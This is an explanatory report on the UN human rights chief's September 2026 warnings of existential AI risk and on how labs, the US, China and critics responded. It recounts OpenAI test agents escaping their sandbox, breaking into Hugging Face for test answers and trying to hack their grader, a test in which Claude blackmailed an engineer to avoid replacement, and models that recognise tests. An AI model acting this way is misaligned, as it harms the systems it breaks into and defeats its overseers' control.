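# How the United States and China responded as the UN warned of existential risk from AI in September 2026

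## What led up to the UN's AI warnings of September 2026?

In September 2026 Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, warned twice within eight days that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could threaten humanity's existence, and asked governments and AI companies to act. President Donald Trump called such fears a hoax. When the head of an American AI company wrote an essay about them, China's foreign ministry dismissed it as fearmongering. These exchanges followed a summer of alarm within the AI industry, which began when one company's AI systems broke into another company's servers.

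Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a frontier lab is a company that builds them. The most relevant American labs here are OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (maker of Claude) and Google; the Chinese ones are DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks on a computer with little human direction. Existential risk, strictly, is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. Some people used the phrase more broadly in September 2026, including Türk, who wrote of "greater existential risks to every aspect of our lives" in a letter reported in Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026).

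Türk has been the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, the organization's chief human rights official and the head of its human rights office (OHCHR), since 2022. He gave the first of the two warnings at the Human Rights Council, a body of 47 states in Geneva that debates human rights and adopts non-binding resolutions.

### The Hugging Face incident

In mid-July 2026 Hugging Face, a company whose platform programmers use to share AI software, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agent came from its own internal test of how well its models could hack. The agents in the test ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and a stronger, unreleased research prototype. To measure the most the models could do, OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards that normally make them refuse such work. The test was supposed to stay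 inside a closed environment, but the agents found a way onto the open internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its production systems to get them.

Hugging Face caught and contained the intrusion without OpenAI's help. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Hugging Face had already gone to the police when OpenAI connected the activity to its own testing some days later. OpenAI says its own security team also noticed the anomaly. The company had an earlier chance to stop the test. A monitoring tool alerted it to suspicious agent activity on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the test could go on, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which cites the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. The agents also got into accounts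 at several other outside services.

OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype and tightened its internal controls, which slowed research somewhat. It also brought in two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behavior. The company paused parts of its frontier-model development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Several outside safety experts thought the episode might have crossed the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's own safety policy, the level at which the company had pledged to halt development until it had better controls. OpenAI had not confirmed whether the episode crossed that threshold when Nolan wrote at the end of July.

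OpenAI's preliminary account of the incident described the models as "hyperfocused" on a narrow testing goal, with protections off by design, so the failure looks mostly like one of containment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later described the agents as a fanatically devoted collective that attacked targets nobody had pointed them at and tried to hack the program grading them. The accounts are compatible. Switching off a model's refusals explains why it will hack when asked, but nobody had asked these agents to hack Hugging Face. They were after the answers to a test, though, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that they were trying to hurt anyone. The incident is good evidence that a lab can temporarily lose control of its agents, but much weaker evidence about extinction. People who later cited it as evidence of that risk also had to assume that future agents would be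 far more capable and no better behaved.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July, employees of the leading labs published a short statement with that title. Pacing means deliberately slowing frontier AI development, by agreement among labs or governments, so that safety work can catch up. The signatories asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" that a deliberate slowdown would require, saying the world currently has none. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

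The statement had 1,224 signatures when the blogger thezvi reproduced it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and 1,273 by 30 July, according to Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development* (2026). Senior signatories included Amodei and several of Anthropic's other co-founders; Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta; and Anca Dragan, who heads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Others worked at Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the French company Mistral. Le360's list of employers includes no Chinese lab.

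Two worries motivated the signatories, and each makes the other worse. The first is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over more of the design and training of their successors, so that each generation may arrive faster than the last. Anthropic had reported in June that Claude was already writing the large majority of the code added to the company's codebase. The second is misalignment, in which a system's goals or behaviour differ from what its developers intended, perhaps in ways that show only once it has more autonomy. A misaligned system that helps build its successor could pass on the fault before anybody finds it.

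The signatories, some of whom set the pace of AI development themselves, said they turned to Washington because of competition. A lab that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, and someone less careful builds the dangerous system a little later anyway. If all the labs slow together, each keeps its place and everyone gains time. But no lab can be sure that the others are keeping their word, so they want a neutral party with government backing to check. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) named the problem after the textbook case in game theory. It also reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed the need to slow development with White House officials, and that OpenAI had helped to shape the statement's wording. The statement was therefore partly a lobbying document from the companies' own leaders, which explains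 its caution but doesn't make it insincere. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause", but wanted to have the option.

In a letter of 4 September, the lead sponsors of what they called the three strongest state laws on frontier AI safety urged the labs to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately (New York State Assembly, 2026). Pachocki wrote in a blog post that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. OpenAI had just released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model so far.

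### A resignation at Anthropic

Türk spoke to the Human Rights Council on Monday 7 September. According to Prothom Alo's *AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity'*, he said he shared "the concerns of industry insiders" about existential risk, and he seemed to allude to the July break-in. The most famous of those insiders had not yet gone public with their concerns.

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic the next day. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, and wrote on the social network X that neither company was acting responsibly. In another post, Coxon wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade. The posts went up late on 8 September in the United States, but the copies in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI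 Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) are timed at 12:04 a.m. on 9 September, so reports give either date. By 17 September the first post had 172 million views.

Coxon's argument was narrower than the headlines suggested. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports Coxon's view that the safety work at the two companies is real but inadequate given the pressure around it, and that researchers who see the hazards carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. Coxon also said that private companies should not be making this decision alone, and thought that preventing a global race might take a measure as drastic as a temporary ban on improving what models can do.

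Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and did not resign, publicly backed Coxon within hours. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. NDTV also reported, though many other reports left this out, that Hubinger thinks the risk from present models is low and worries about superintelligence that arises from recursive self-improvement.

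The 10% figure is one expert's judgement. Hubinger did not derive it from a model or from a record of past cases, which does not exist. The two posts do show that people close to the work hold these beliefs sincerely. Critics had often doubted this, suspecting that talk of doom was a way to advertise how powerful the product is. But Coxon left two months before any Anthropic equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. A reporter at Fortune (2026) complained instead that yet another doomsday post leaves the public "unsettled, anxious, and unsure what to do next". Four days after the resignation, Amodei published a proposal for what to do next.

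### Amodei's essay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on Saturday 12 September, Amodei (2026) argues that the industry must improve AI's capabilities more slowly. The essay opens with the benefits Amodei expects from AI, including cures for most major diseases within five to ten years, and then gives two reasons for a change of mind about speed.

The first is that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps to build the next generation of AI. The second is the Hugging Face incident. Amodei concedes that it did little damage, but says a more capable and similarly misaligned swarm of agents could have caused a catastrophe. In the forecast that made the headlines, he says that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to seize "the entire internet" with a lasting botnet (a network of hijacked computers under common control),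 at a possible cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Amodei calls this "my worry", and it assumes that capabilities keep rising at the current rate and that alignment does not improve much in the meantime. The evidence of recursive self-improvement supports the first assumption, and for the second Amodei points to similar but less severe incidents at other companies, including Anthropic.

Press accounts sometimes narrowed the forecast. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, gives the right range in the headline but writes "within half a year" in the first paragraph. Counted from the date of the essay, the window runs from March to September 2027, so nothing that happened by early December 2026 could confirm or refute the forecast. The forecast is also much less severe than what Coxon and Hubinger were talking about. An AI takeover of the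 internet would be a disaster on the scale of a very large economic crisis, though Amodei adds that the damage would keep growing if AI became more powerful without guardrails.

Amodei is explicit that pacing does not mean halting the training of models. Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outsiders would confirm that they had. The plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

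1. Each frontier lab gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check safety practices, report incidents and examine how the company trains its models. Banks in some countries already work alongside resident supervisors in this way. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once, whatever others did, and called on governments to require it of the other labs.
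2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need government support.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

The case for pacing AI development depends on how the extra time would be used. When campaigners called for a pause in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense, because the models of that year could not act coherently in the world, let alone deceive or hack. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of 2026 do misbehave in ways researchers can learn from. In Amodei's view, spending an extra year or two on alignment before models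 reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. The delay would also give society time to consider how it wants to use the technology.

China makes the plan difficult. Amodei agrees with Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, that "a Chinese lead in AI would pose grave danger for the United States". He gives two reasons, in a passage that *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes in full. Projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would run the alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent. If those projects avoided the risks, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Amodei concludes that the democracies can slow down only by the size of their lead, because China would overtake them if they slowed by more.

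A six-month lead allows six months of caution, and Amodei hopes for a year or two. If the American lead is shorter than that, the plan needs China's cooperation, because the remaining time has to come from a slowdown that Chinese labs join. This also explains the support for export controls, the US limits on selling advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Anything that holds Chinese labs back lengthens the lead and gives the democracies more time for caution. Anthropic had pressed for such limits well before the essay. In July, Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that the company wanted tighter controls because Chinese rivals were closing the gap through distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. In a paper about where the competition might stand in 2028, Anthropic likewise urged policymakers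 to restrict Chinese labs' access to computing power and lock in the American lead.

Amodei wants both to hold China back and to negotiate with it, and critics objected to this combination. In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a reader's letter in The Straits Times, a freelance policy adviser argued that no government will negotiate after hearing itself described as "authoritarian" and a "grave danger". The adviser also cited research in which hostile descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate with it against a shared threat, but admitted that the research concerned voters, not leaders. Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei never specifies what a lead consists of. A better model cannot produce drones without factories, minerals and engineers. Bauschard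 also finds it inconsistent that Amodei describes advanced AI as something that may escape human control when writing about safety, but as an obedient weapon of whichever state owns it when writing about China.

That last point is less damaging than it looks, because Amodei gives separate reasons why a Chinese lead could be dangerous whether or not the systems obey. The objection about what a lead consists of is stronger, because the democracies have to measure the lead to work out how long they may slow down. Beijing replied with a charge of fearmongering, which questioned the motive behind the essay but didn't address what a lead consists of.

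Some American critics also questioned Anthropic's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public, and asked why the industry should police itself. The plan's first step partly answers this, since it relies on outside evaluators and includes a request that governments make them compulsory. But Anthropic would still play a large part in designing the rules. In November, Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), in which he proposes principles for AI legislation.

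Amodei's main rivals backed him within two days. Altman posted over the weekend that pacing would be "well worth this cost" and that no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness. In the same post, he wrote, "Where we will need the help of our government is for international coordination," according to the Associated Press story in ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). Altman thus endorsed slowing down and a government role in international coordination, while Amodei's plan also wants government support for coordination among the American companies. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and the AI lab xAI, also backed Amodei publicly, according to The New Indian Express' *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026), and the Associated Press listed him among the executives calling for greater government oversight. UN News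 counted leaders at Google among those who agreed. However, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, described the risks as overblown.

### Timeline, July to 24 September 2026

Reports of Türk's letter mentioned it alongside Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay. The letter came after both, and in it Türk welcomed the essay. The speech to the Human Rights Council came before the resignation and the essay.

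| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent has broken into its systems |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its own models were responsible |
| 28 July | Lab employees publish "Pacing the Frontier" |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report on the break-in |
| 4 September | State lawmakers urge the labs to agree on a pacing framework |
| **7 September** | **Türk warns the Human Rights Council of an existential risk to humanity** |
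| 8 September | Coxon resigns from Anthropic; Hubinger puts the risk above 10% within a decade |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes "We Must Pace the Frontier" |
| 12–14 September | Altman and Musk declare their support |
| **14 September** | **Türk sends an open letter to states and AI companies**; Trump calls the fears a hoax the same day |
| 24 September | *The Straits Times* prints the letter objecting to Amodei's language on China, in the week set for a summit between Trump and President Xi Jinping |

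## What did Volker Türk and other UN figures say and ask for?

Türk gave his first warning in a half-hour speech at the opening of the Human Rights Council's 63rd session. He spent roughly a tenth of the speech on AI, after discussing the wars in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza and before turning to the climate. It was his first address to the Council since July, when he won a second four-year term despite opposition from Moscow and Washington, GDN Online reports. In the same speech he demanded accountability for deaths in immigration custody in the United States and criticised China over Tibet and Xinjiang, so he was also at odds with the two countries that lead AI development over matters other than AI.

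### The speech of 7 September

In the UN's transcript, *HRC63* (Türk, 2026), Türk opened his remarks on AI by telling the Council that almost everyone agrees AI needs governing, "but where is the action?" He argued that delay helps only the big technology companies, their owners and their enablers. He went on, in the cleaner wording of UNOG Newsroom's *UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Volker Türk’s Global Update*, "A handful of men has almost unlimited power over AI". These men talk about freedom, he said, but mostly mean the freedom to exploit people's data.

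Türk acknowledged some progress, including two new UN bodies, the Global Dialogue on AI and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and steps by the European Commission on the accountability of online platforms and by South Korea on AI governance. He then said he shared the fear of industry insiders that advanced AI could pose an existential risk to humanity. He gave no probability, date or mechanism, and cited the insiders instead of making his own case.

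He gave two examples of AI that is "too powerful": a system that escapes its testing environment, and one that blackmails its developers to avoid being turned off. The escape resembles the Hugging Face break-in, which did real damage to the company. A spokeswoman for his office mentioned the break-in when she explained the danger, according to Michael West Media's *AI could pose existential risk to humanity*. The blackmail probably refers to a test that Anthropic described in May 2025, which used a scenario built to provoke bad behaviour. Researchers gave the model Claude Opus 4 access to the emails of an invented company, from which it could learn that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair.

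"Too powerful" is also an odd description of both cases, because a fairly weak model can attempt blackmail, and a very strong one that did what its developers intended would not. The examples show misbehaviour, which becomes more dangerous as capability grows. If power itself is the problem, governments should cap what models can do, whereas misbehaviour calls for better alignment and containment from developers and some way for outsiders to check their work. Türk's demands are mostly remedies for misbehaviour.

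Türk's broadest demand was for "cast iron guarantees" on the safety and security of AI, "before it is too late". He did not ask for a pause or a slowdown in the speech, though requiring literal guarantees would stop frontier development, because no lab can guarantee how its most capable models will behave. The phrase makes more sense as a statement of how much assurance he wants, with his more specific demands as the way to get it.

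Red lines are agreed limits on what AI systems may never do or be used for. Türk asked for them "at a minimum", both from the countries that host AI and from those in its supply chains, which extend well beyond the United States and China. The most advanced AI chips come mainly from factories in Taiwan that depend on machines from the Netherlands, so a few places with no leading lab still have some influence over who can build frontier models. Türk didn't specify any red lines, but the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, signed by more than 200 prominent people in September 2025, had suggested several, including bans on giving AI control of nuclear weapons and on systems that copy themselves without human approval. It asked governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026. Escape from a test and blackmail would be natural additions, since evaluators can look for both.

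He also called for independent verification and much stronger collaboration on security within the industry. He did not say who should do the verifying or what they should be allowed to see. He promised to write to AI companies within days to urge them to take whatever steps were already within their control.

The remaining requests had little to do with existential risk. Türk wanted governments to consider how AI affects employment, democracy and the environment, and thought it "little wonder" that some people refuse to use it. In the part of the speech about war, he cited reports that fully autonomous Russian drones had killed three Ukrainians in August and that Ukraine had tested similar weapons. He joined calls for an urgent ban on weapons that can kill without human involvement, which was his only call to ban an AI-related technology. The Nightly's *UN rights chief Volker Turk warns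 artificial intelligence could pose ‘existential risk’* (2026) also covers that appeal.

Some accounts made the speech sound firmer than it was. In the UN News story republished as Global Issues' *AI*, Türk warns that AI could become impossible to control without "binding rules, independent oversight and clear limits". The transcript's passage on AI does not mention binding rules, and neither does Raja's *UN* (2026), which otherwise follows the passage almost sentence by sentence. On 7 September Türk asked for agreed lines and did not specify their legal form, though he may well want binding rules.

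### Did Türk name any companies?

Press reports disagree about whether Türk told the Council which companies he meant. According to The News International's *UN rights chief names 4 AI giants* (2026), he named Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as having "almost unlimited power". Reuters reported that he did not name any companies.

Reuters is right. The transcript was generated automatically and contains errors, but its passage on AI is in English, has no gaps, and agrees with the UN's edited text. Türk spoke of a handful of men and did not identify them or their employers. The mistake probably began with the agency report. The copy published by Michael West Media says Türk spoke "without naming any", then adds a background sentence listing the top AI companies as Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The News International attributes the same four names to Türk. It also misquotes his sentence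 about what he and "some industry experts" fear, so it is a poor guide to his wording in general.

The error affects how the speech looks from Washington and Beijing. All four companies are American, so if Türk had singled them out, he would have seemed to be blaming one country's industry. His actual words apply equally to the people who run DeepSeek, Z.ai or Moonshot.

### The letter of 14 September

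Türk had promised a message to companies, but the open letter he sent a week later was addressed to states as well. According to the AFP report in The New Indian Express, he sent it to "countries and AI developers" and shared it with the media. Neither AFP nor UN News lists the recipients. Nor does *В ООН призвали к срочным мерам из-за беспрецедентных рисков со стороны ИИ* (2026), from the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ (RAPSI), which translates long extracts from the copy on the human rights office's website. It is therefore not established that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot each received one. Türk did mean to address companies in both countries, though, since he described those in the United States and China as "at the forefront" of the technology.

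The letter's central claim is that voluntary self-regulation is "nowhere near sufficient". According to the UN News account in Global Issues, Türk thinks self-regulation does not deal with the harm AI already does and will not stop advanced autonomous models from getting around human safeguards.

In the extracts from РАПСИ, he writes that governments and companies are moving basic services onto AI platforms in ways that leave people at the margins of society even worse off. He says demand for ever larger datasets, combined with powerful new surveillance tools, is eroding privacy, perhaps irreversibly. He adds that AI disinformation campaigns are already distorting public debate and putting pressure on democratic institutions.

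He also objects to self-regulation on principle. He wrote that the world depends almost entirely on "a small number of powerful companies" to choose well for everyone, and that no company should decide by itself which risks the world must accept. This objection would hold even if every lab were careful, because the people who bear the risk have no vote in the company that takes it. The problem also arose in practice that summer, when outside experts asked whether the Hugging Face episode had crossed the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's safety policy, and only OpenAI was in a position to apply the policy.

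Türk nevertheless gave a qualified welcome to industry self-regulation, particularly Amodei's pacing proposal. He wanted human rights due diligence from companies across the whole sector, including agreed safety standards. The term comes from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. It requires a company to work out what harm its activities may do to people, act to prevent it, check whether the measures worked and report on them publicly. Türk also asked for independent monitoring of how companies apply the standards. In the Russian version, this monitoring is both "internal" and independent, which suggests units inside the companies with some protection from management.

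He placed a heavier duty on "the handful of States" that host frontier companies. He asked them to:

- require the companies to carry out human rights due diligence, and hold them accountable if they do not act responsibly;
- make them report serious incidents;
- arrange independent and technically competent checks of what AI agents can do, with access to the models, the documentation and the testing environments;
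- monitor continuously whether the companies respect human rights.

Türk also said the United States and China should align their approaches so that competition between them does not become "a race to the bottom". He called on states and companies to work through multilateral forums on a plan, based on international human rights law, for governing frontier models.

He divided the work this way because human rights treaties bind states, which must respect rights themselves and protect people from abuse by private parties, including companies. Companies have only a "responsibility" under the Guiding Principles, which no court enforces directly unless a state turns it into law. CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle* describes a report in which Türk's office applied the same reasoning to AI, submitted to the Council's previous session. In that report, states'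 duties cover AI systems from design and development through sale to operation, with particular attention to high-risk public and military uses.

Türk said unchecked AI threatens rights including life, food, privacy, health and security. The United States and China have each ratified only one of the two covenants that cover these rights. Life, privacy and security of the person fall under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the United States ratified in 1992 and China has signed but not ratified. Food and health fall under the covenant on economic, social and cultural rights, which China ratified in 2001 and the United States has only signed. An appeal to "international human rights law" therefore does not invoke a single set of treaty obligations that both governments share.

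The Guiding Principles suit the subject of human extinction better than one might expect, though they were not written with it in mind. Under them, companies should deal first with the most severe harms, judged by how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and whether it can be put right afterwards. A permanent loss of control over AI would rank highest on all three. The principles are less helpful for judging likelihood, because a mining company can look at past accidents but a lab estimating the probability of a takeover has no such record.

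Türk's demands are closer to Amodei's plan than "nowhere near sufficient" suggests. Both want common safety standards and outside evaluators with deep access to the models, and Amodei had also asked governments to make outside evaluation compulsory. They differ more on scope. Amodei's evaluators would concentrate on safety, whereas Türk's checks would also have to cover privacy, discrimination and the treatment of people who depend on public services. Amodei also wants a slowdown, which UN News, AFP and РАПСИ do not report among Türk's demands.

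### Two meanings of "existential"

In the speech, Türk called AI a possible existential risk "to humanity", which uses the term in its strict sense. In the letter, he wrote of "greater existential risks to every aspect of our lives", a broader and vaguer phrase that includes risks to jobs, privacy and elections.

Türk did not elaborate on the risk in his speech, but a spokeswoman for his office said that failures of powerful AI systems could disrupt critical infrastructure and democratic institutions, according to the agency report in Michael West Media. She pointed to the "dangerous agent-training behaviours" in the Hugging Face incident as a sign that frontier capabilities were advancing faster than the safeguards. In the letter, Türk wrote that failures of agentic AI could paralyse vital services, disrupt communications, destabilise infrastructure and undermine democratic institutions,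 and that systems designed to cause such harm could do worse.

Most of these disasters would not be existential in the strict sense, which requires permanent damage. Engineers can restore a power grid, and countries have rebuilt democratic institutions after losing them. Türk may have had permanence in mind when he wrote that humanity was on the cusp of "irreversible change", but he did not explain what would make the change irreversible. His scenario is much closer to Amodei's forecast of a swarm that seizes the internet than to AI killing everyone, the outcome Hubinger estimated the chance of.

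Türk also kept the stricter meaning. According to UN News's account of the letter, AI safety must include making sure that AI does not destroy humanity, and must also actively protect people, communities, institutions and future generations. He seems to hold both views and to use one word for them. As a result, a reader who thinks extinction is far-fetched may dismiss the whole letter, although its claims about surveillance and public services do not depend on extinction. A government that rejects the talk of extinction should still answer Türk's concern about what happens when AI agents bring down a hospital network.

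In February, at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, Türk told UN News (2026) that inequity, bias and discrimination were the biggest human rights risk from the rapid expansion of AI. He also warned that developers who lack a deep understanding of basic social and ethical principles risk creating "Frankenstein's monster". By September he was emphasizing that danger most. The most likely reasons for the change are the Hugging Face incident, which his spokeswoman cited, and the worries that people inside the labs had openly expressed, which he cited himself.

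### Guterres and the scientific panel

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, followed with his own statement on 16 September. He had already said in June 2023 that the world must heed the warnings of hundreds of researchers and executives who had compared the risk of extinction from AI with that of nuclear war. At that time, he also spoke favourably of a UN agency for AI modelled on the one for atomic energy.

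By July 2026 Guterres was talking mostly about standards. At the opening of the Global Dialogue on AI in Geneva, in remarks published by the United Nations, he made safety the first of four priorities and asked countries to agree on how to test systems, measure risk and assign responsibility. He said frontier systems in particular needed common baselines and common methods for evaluating and verifying risks, and that without them a patchwork of incompatible rules would raise costs, divide the world and protect no one. This is Türk's call for verification framed as technical standards, which governments may find easier to accept because they don't first have to agree about extinction. Guterres and the president of the Red Cross also renewed a joint appeal for stricter controls on autonomous weapons, according to UNOG Newsroom.

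In the same July remarks, Guterres said the new UN scientific panel supplies the evidence and the new Dialogue gives the world direction. In news reports on 22 September, some of the panel's 40 members warned against apocalyptic rhetoric about AI. The panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists in the world, is among the best-known defenders of warnings that AI could be catastrophic. Members serve in a personal capacity, so neither side speaks for the UN or for the panel as a whole.

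The disagreement predates the panel. In 2023, the *Nature* editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that doomsday talk distracts from harms that are already happening, encourages countries to race for a technology that sounds all-powerful, and lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate about regulation.

These objections apply only partly to Türk. He devoted much of the letter to present harms, and he asked the two leading countries to stop racing. The point about who dominates the debate is harder for him to answer. He complained that a handful of men have too much power over AI, but relied on the word of people who work for them for his most serious claim about it. He had some reason to, since insiders know most about what the unreleased models do. But a UN official who wants the world to depend less on the labs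 would have a stronger case with evidence from outside them, which the scientific panel is supposed to provide.

Bengio answered many of the critics in a 2024 essay, *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. He accepts that experts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and when it might come. He sees this uncertainty as a reason for precaution, because nobody yet knows how to ensure that an AI more capable than humans would behave as its developers intend, and a mistake could be irreversible. He also argues that society can work on present and future harms at the same time.

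In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction crowds out other concerns. In three survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, participants who were shown headlines about catastrophic risk from AI became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and disinformation, which remained the greater concern. The result weakens the claim that existential warnings distract from other harms, at least for the public, but the experiments didn't test how ministers and diplomats divide their limited time or what editors choose to print. The coverage of Türk's speech gives the critics some support on that last point, because many headlines led with the existential risk, and his remarks about jobs, democracy and the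 environment got far less attention.

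## What power did the UN have, and how did the two countries act there?

Türk could ask governments and companies to act but could not force them to. The General Assembly, where all 193 member states have a vote, created his post in 1993 to promote human rights and discuss them with governments. As High Commissioner, he can investigate, publish reports, criticise states and companies by name, bring people together and recommend laws. He cannot give orders, impose fines or inspect a company that refuses to let him in.

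The Human Rights Council cannot bind states, and the countries with the largest AI developers have no obligation to listen to it, according to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026). General Assembly resolutions on subjects like AI are only recommendations. The Security Council can adopt binding decisions, but the United States and China are permanent members and can veto them. A treaty would bind only the states that joined it. Neither country could therefore be bound by a UN rule on AI without its consent, and such a rule would apply to their companies only through national law.

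### What Türk and the Council could still do

Türk's office has named companies before. In 2016 the Council asked it to list businesses involved in certain activities in Israeli settlements in the occupied territories. The office published 112 names in 2020, after long delays and over objections from Israel and the United States. The list carried no legal penalty, but campaigners and investors could use it to put pressure on the companies. Türk could publish a similar account of which frontier labs allow outside evaluators in and report accidents. The Next Web writes as if he had already named companies in his speech, repeating an error other outlets made.

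The Council can appoint independent experts, set up commissions of inquiry and order research. In July 2026 it asked Türk's office for a comprehensive study of how disinformation spread with AI affects human rights, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Human Rights Council Urges Governments to Respect, Protect Freedom of Expression*. The Council could request a similar study of the frontier labs. But the researchers would have to rely on published evidence and whatever governments and companies chose to show them, so a study could not replace the independent verification that Türk wanted.

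The office was also under serious financial strain and had to cut staff because the United States had stopped funding UN agencies, according to Global Issues' *A Divided Vote for the UN’s Human Rights Chief* (2026). It will therefore struggle to hire people who can evaluate frontier models, whatever the Council asks of it.

### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN's two new AI bodies come from General Assembly resolution 79/325, which Digital Policy Alert dates to 26 August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviews existing research and publishes a yearly report, which may inform policy but not prescribe it. It most resembles the UN's climate panel, except that governments approve the climate panel's summaries line by line. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting at which governments discuss the subject with companies, researchers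 and campaigners. Mishra writes in *AI must not decide humanity’s fate, UN chief warns Security Council* that the aim was to connect science with policy, let every country take part and reduce fragmentation. Both bodies deal only with civilian AI, and neither can demand access to a model.

Johnson, in *From AI to ‘killer robots’*, reports that the panel warned in June 2026, before Türk spoke, that AI could do catastrophic damage, either by itself or in the hands of people who mean harm. The panel also found that the technology was developing faster than scientists could understand it or governments could adapt. Türk could have cited these findings in September to give his speech some evidence from outside the labs.

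In *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, Guterres summed up the panel's report for the governments that met in Geneva on 6 July. He said AI had reached a billion people in two years, where the internet took 15, and was making more choices with less human oversight. A handful of companies and countries held the computing power, data and talent behind the most advanced systems. AI-generated lies could now persuade people as effectively as the truth. Johnson also quotes Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, who told the meeting that tests had shown frontier models could deceive people and recognise when they were being tested. This matters for Türk's demand for independent checks, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use.

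Much of what Guterres proposed in July was about access and protection. He wanted a pledge from companies on child safety and a global fund to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power in poorer countries. More than 20 states had nominated research centres for a network to share expertise. He contrasted public spending on AI in developing countries with private investment in AI infrastructure, which had approached half a trillion dollars in the previous year. (Johnson's article gives this as 500 trillion, which must be a slip.)

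The Dialogue meets again in New York in May 2027, eight months after Türk's letter and within the period when Amodei feared that a swarm of agents might be able to seize the internet. A body that meets once a year can help governments find common ground, but it is badly suited to emergencies.

### How the two countries voted and spoke on AI

In 2024 the United States and China each led a General Assembly resolution on AI, and each supported the other's. Two years later they took opposite sides in a vote on the scientific panel. The table includes the vote on Türk's second term, which affected how the United States received him, though it was not about AI.

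| Date | UN vote or debate | Result | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 March 2024 | General Assembly resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI | Adopted without a vote | Led it | Co-sponsored it |
| 1 July 2024 | General Assembly resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity | Adopted without a vote | Supported it | Led it |
| 24 September 2025 | Security Council debate on AI | No decision | Rejected "centralized control" by international bodies | Called for consensus on global governance |
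| 12 February 2026 | General Assembly vote on the scientific panel's 40 members | 117 to 2, with 2 abstentions | Against | For |
| July 2026 | General Assembly vote on Türk's second term | 144 to 10, with 13 abstentions | Against | Not among the ten opponents |

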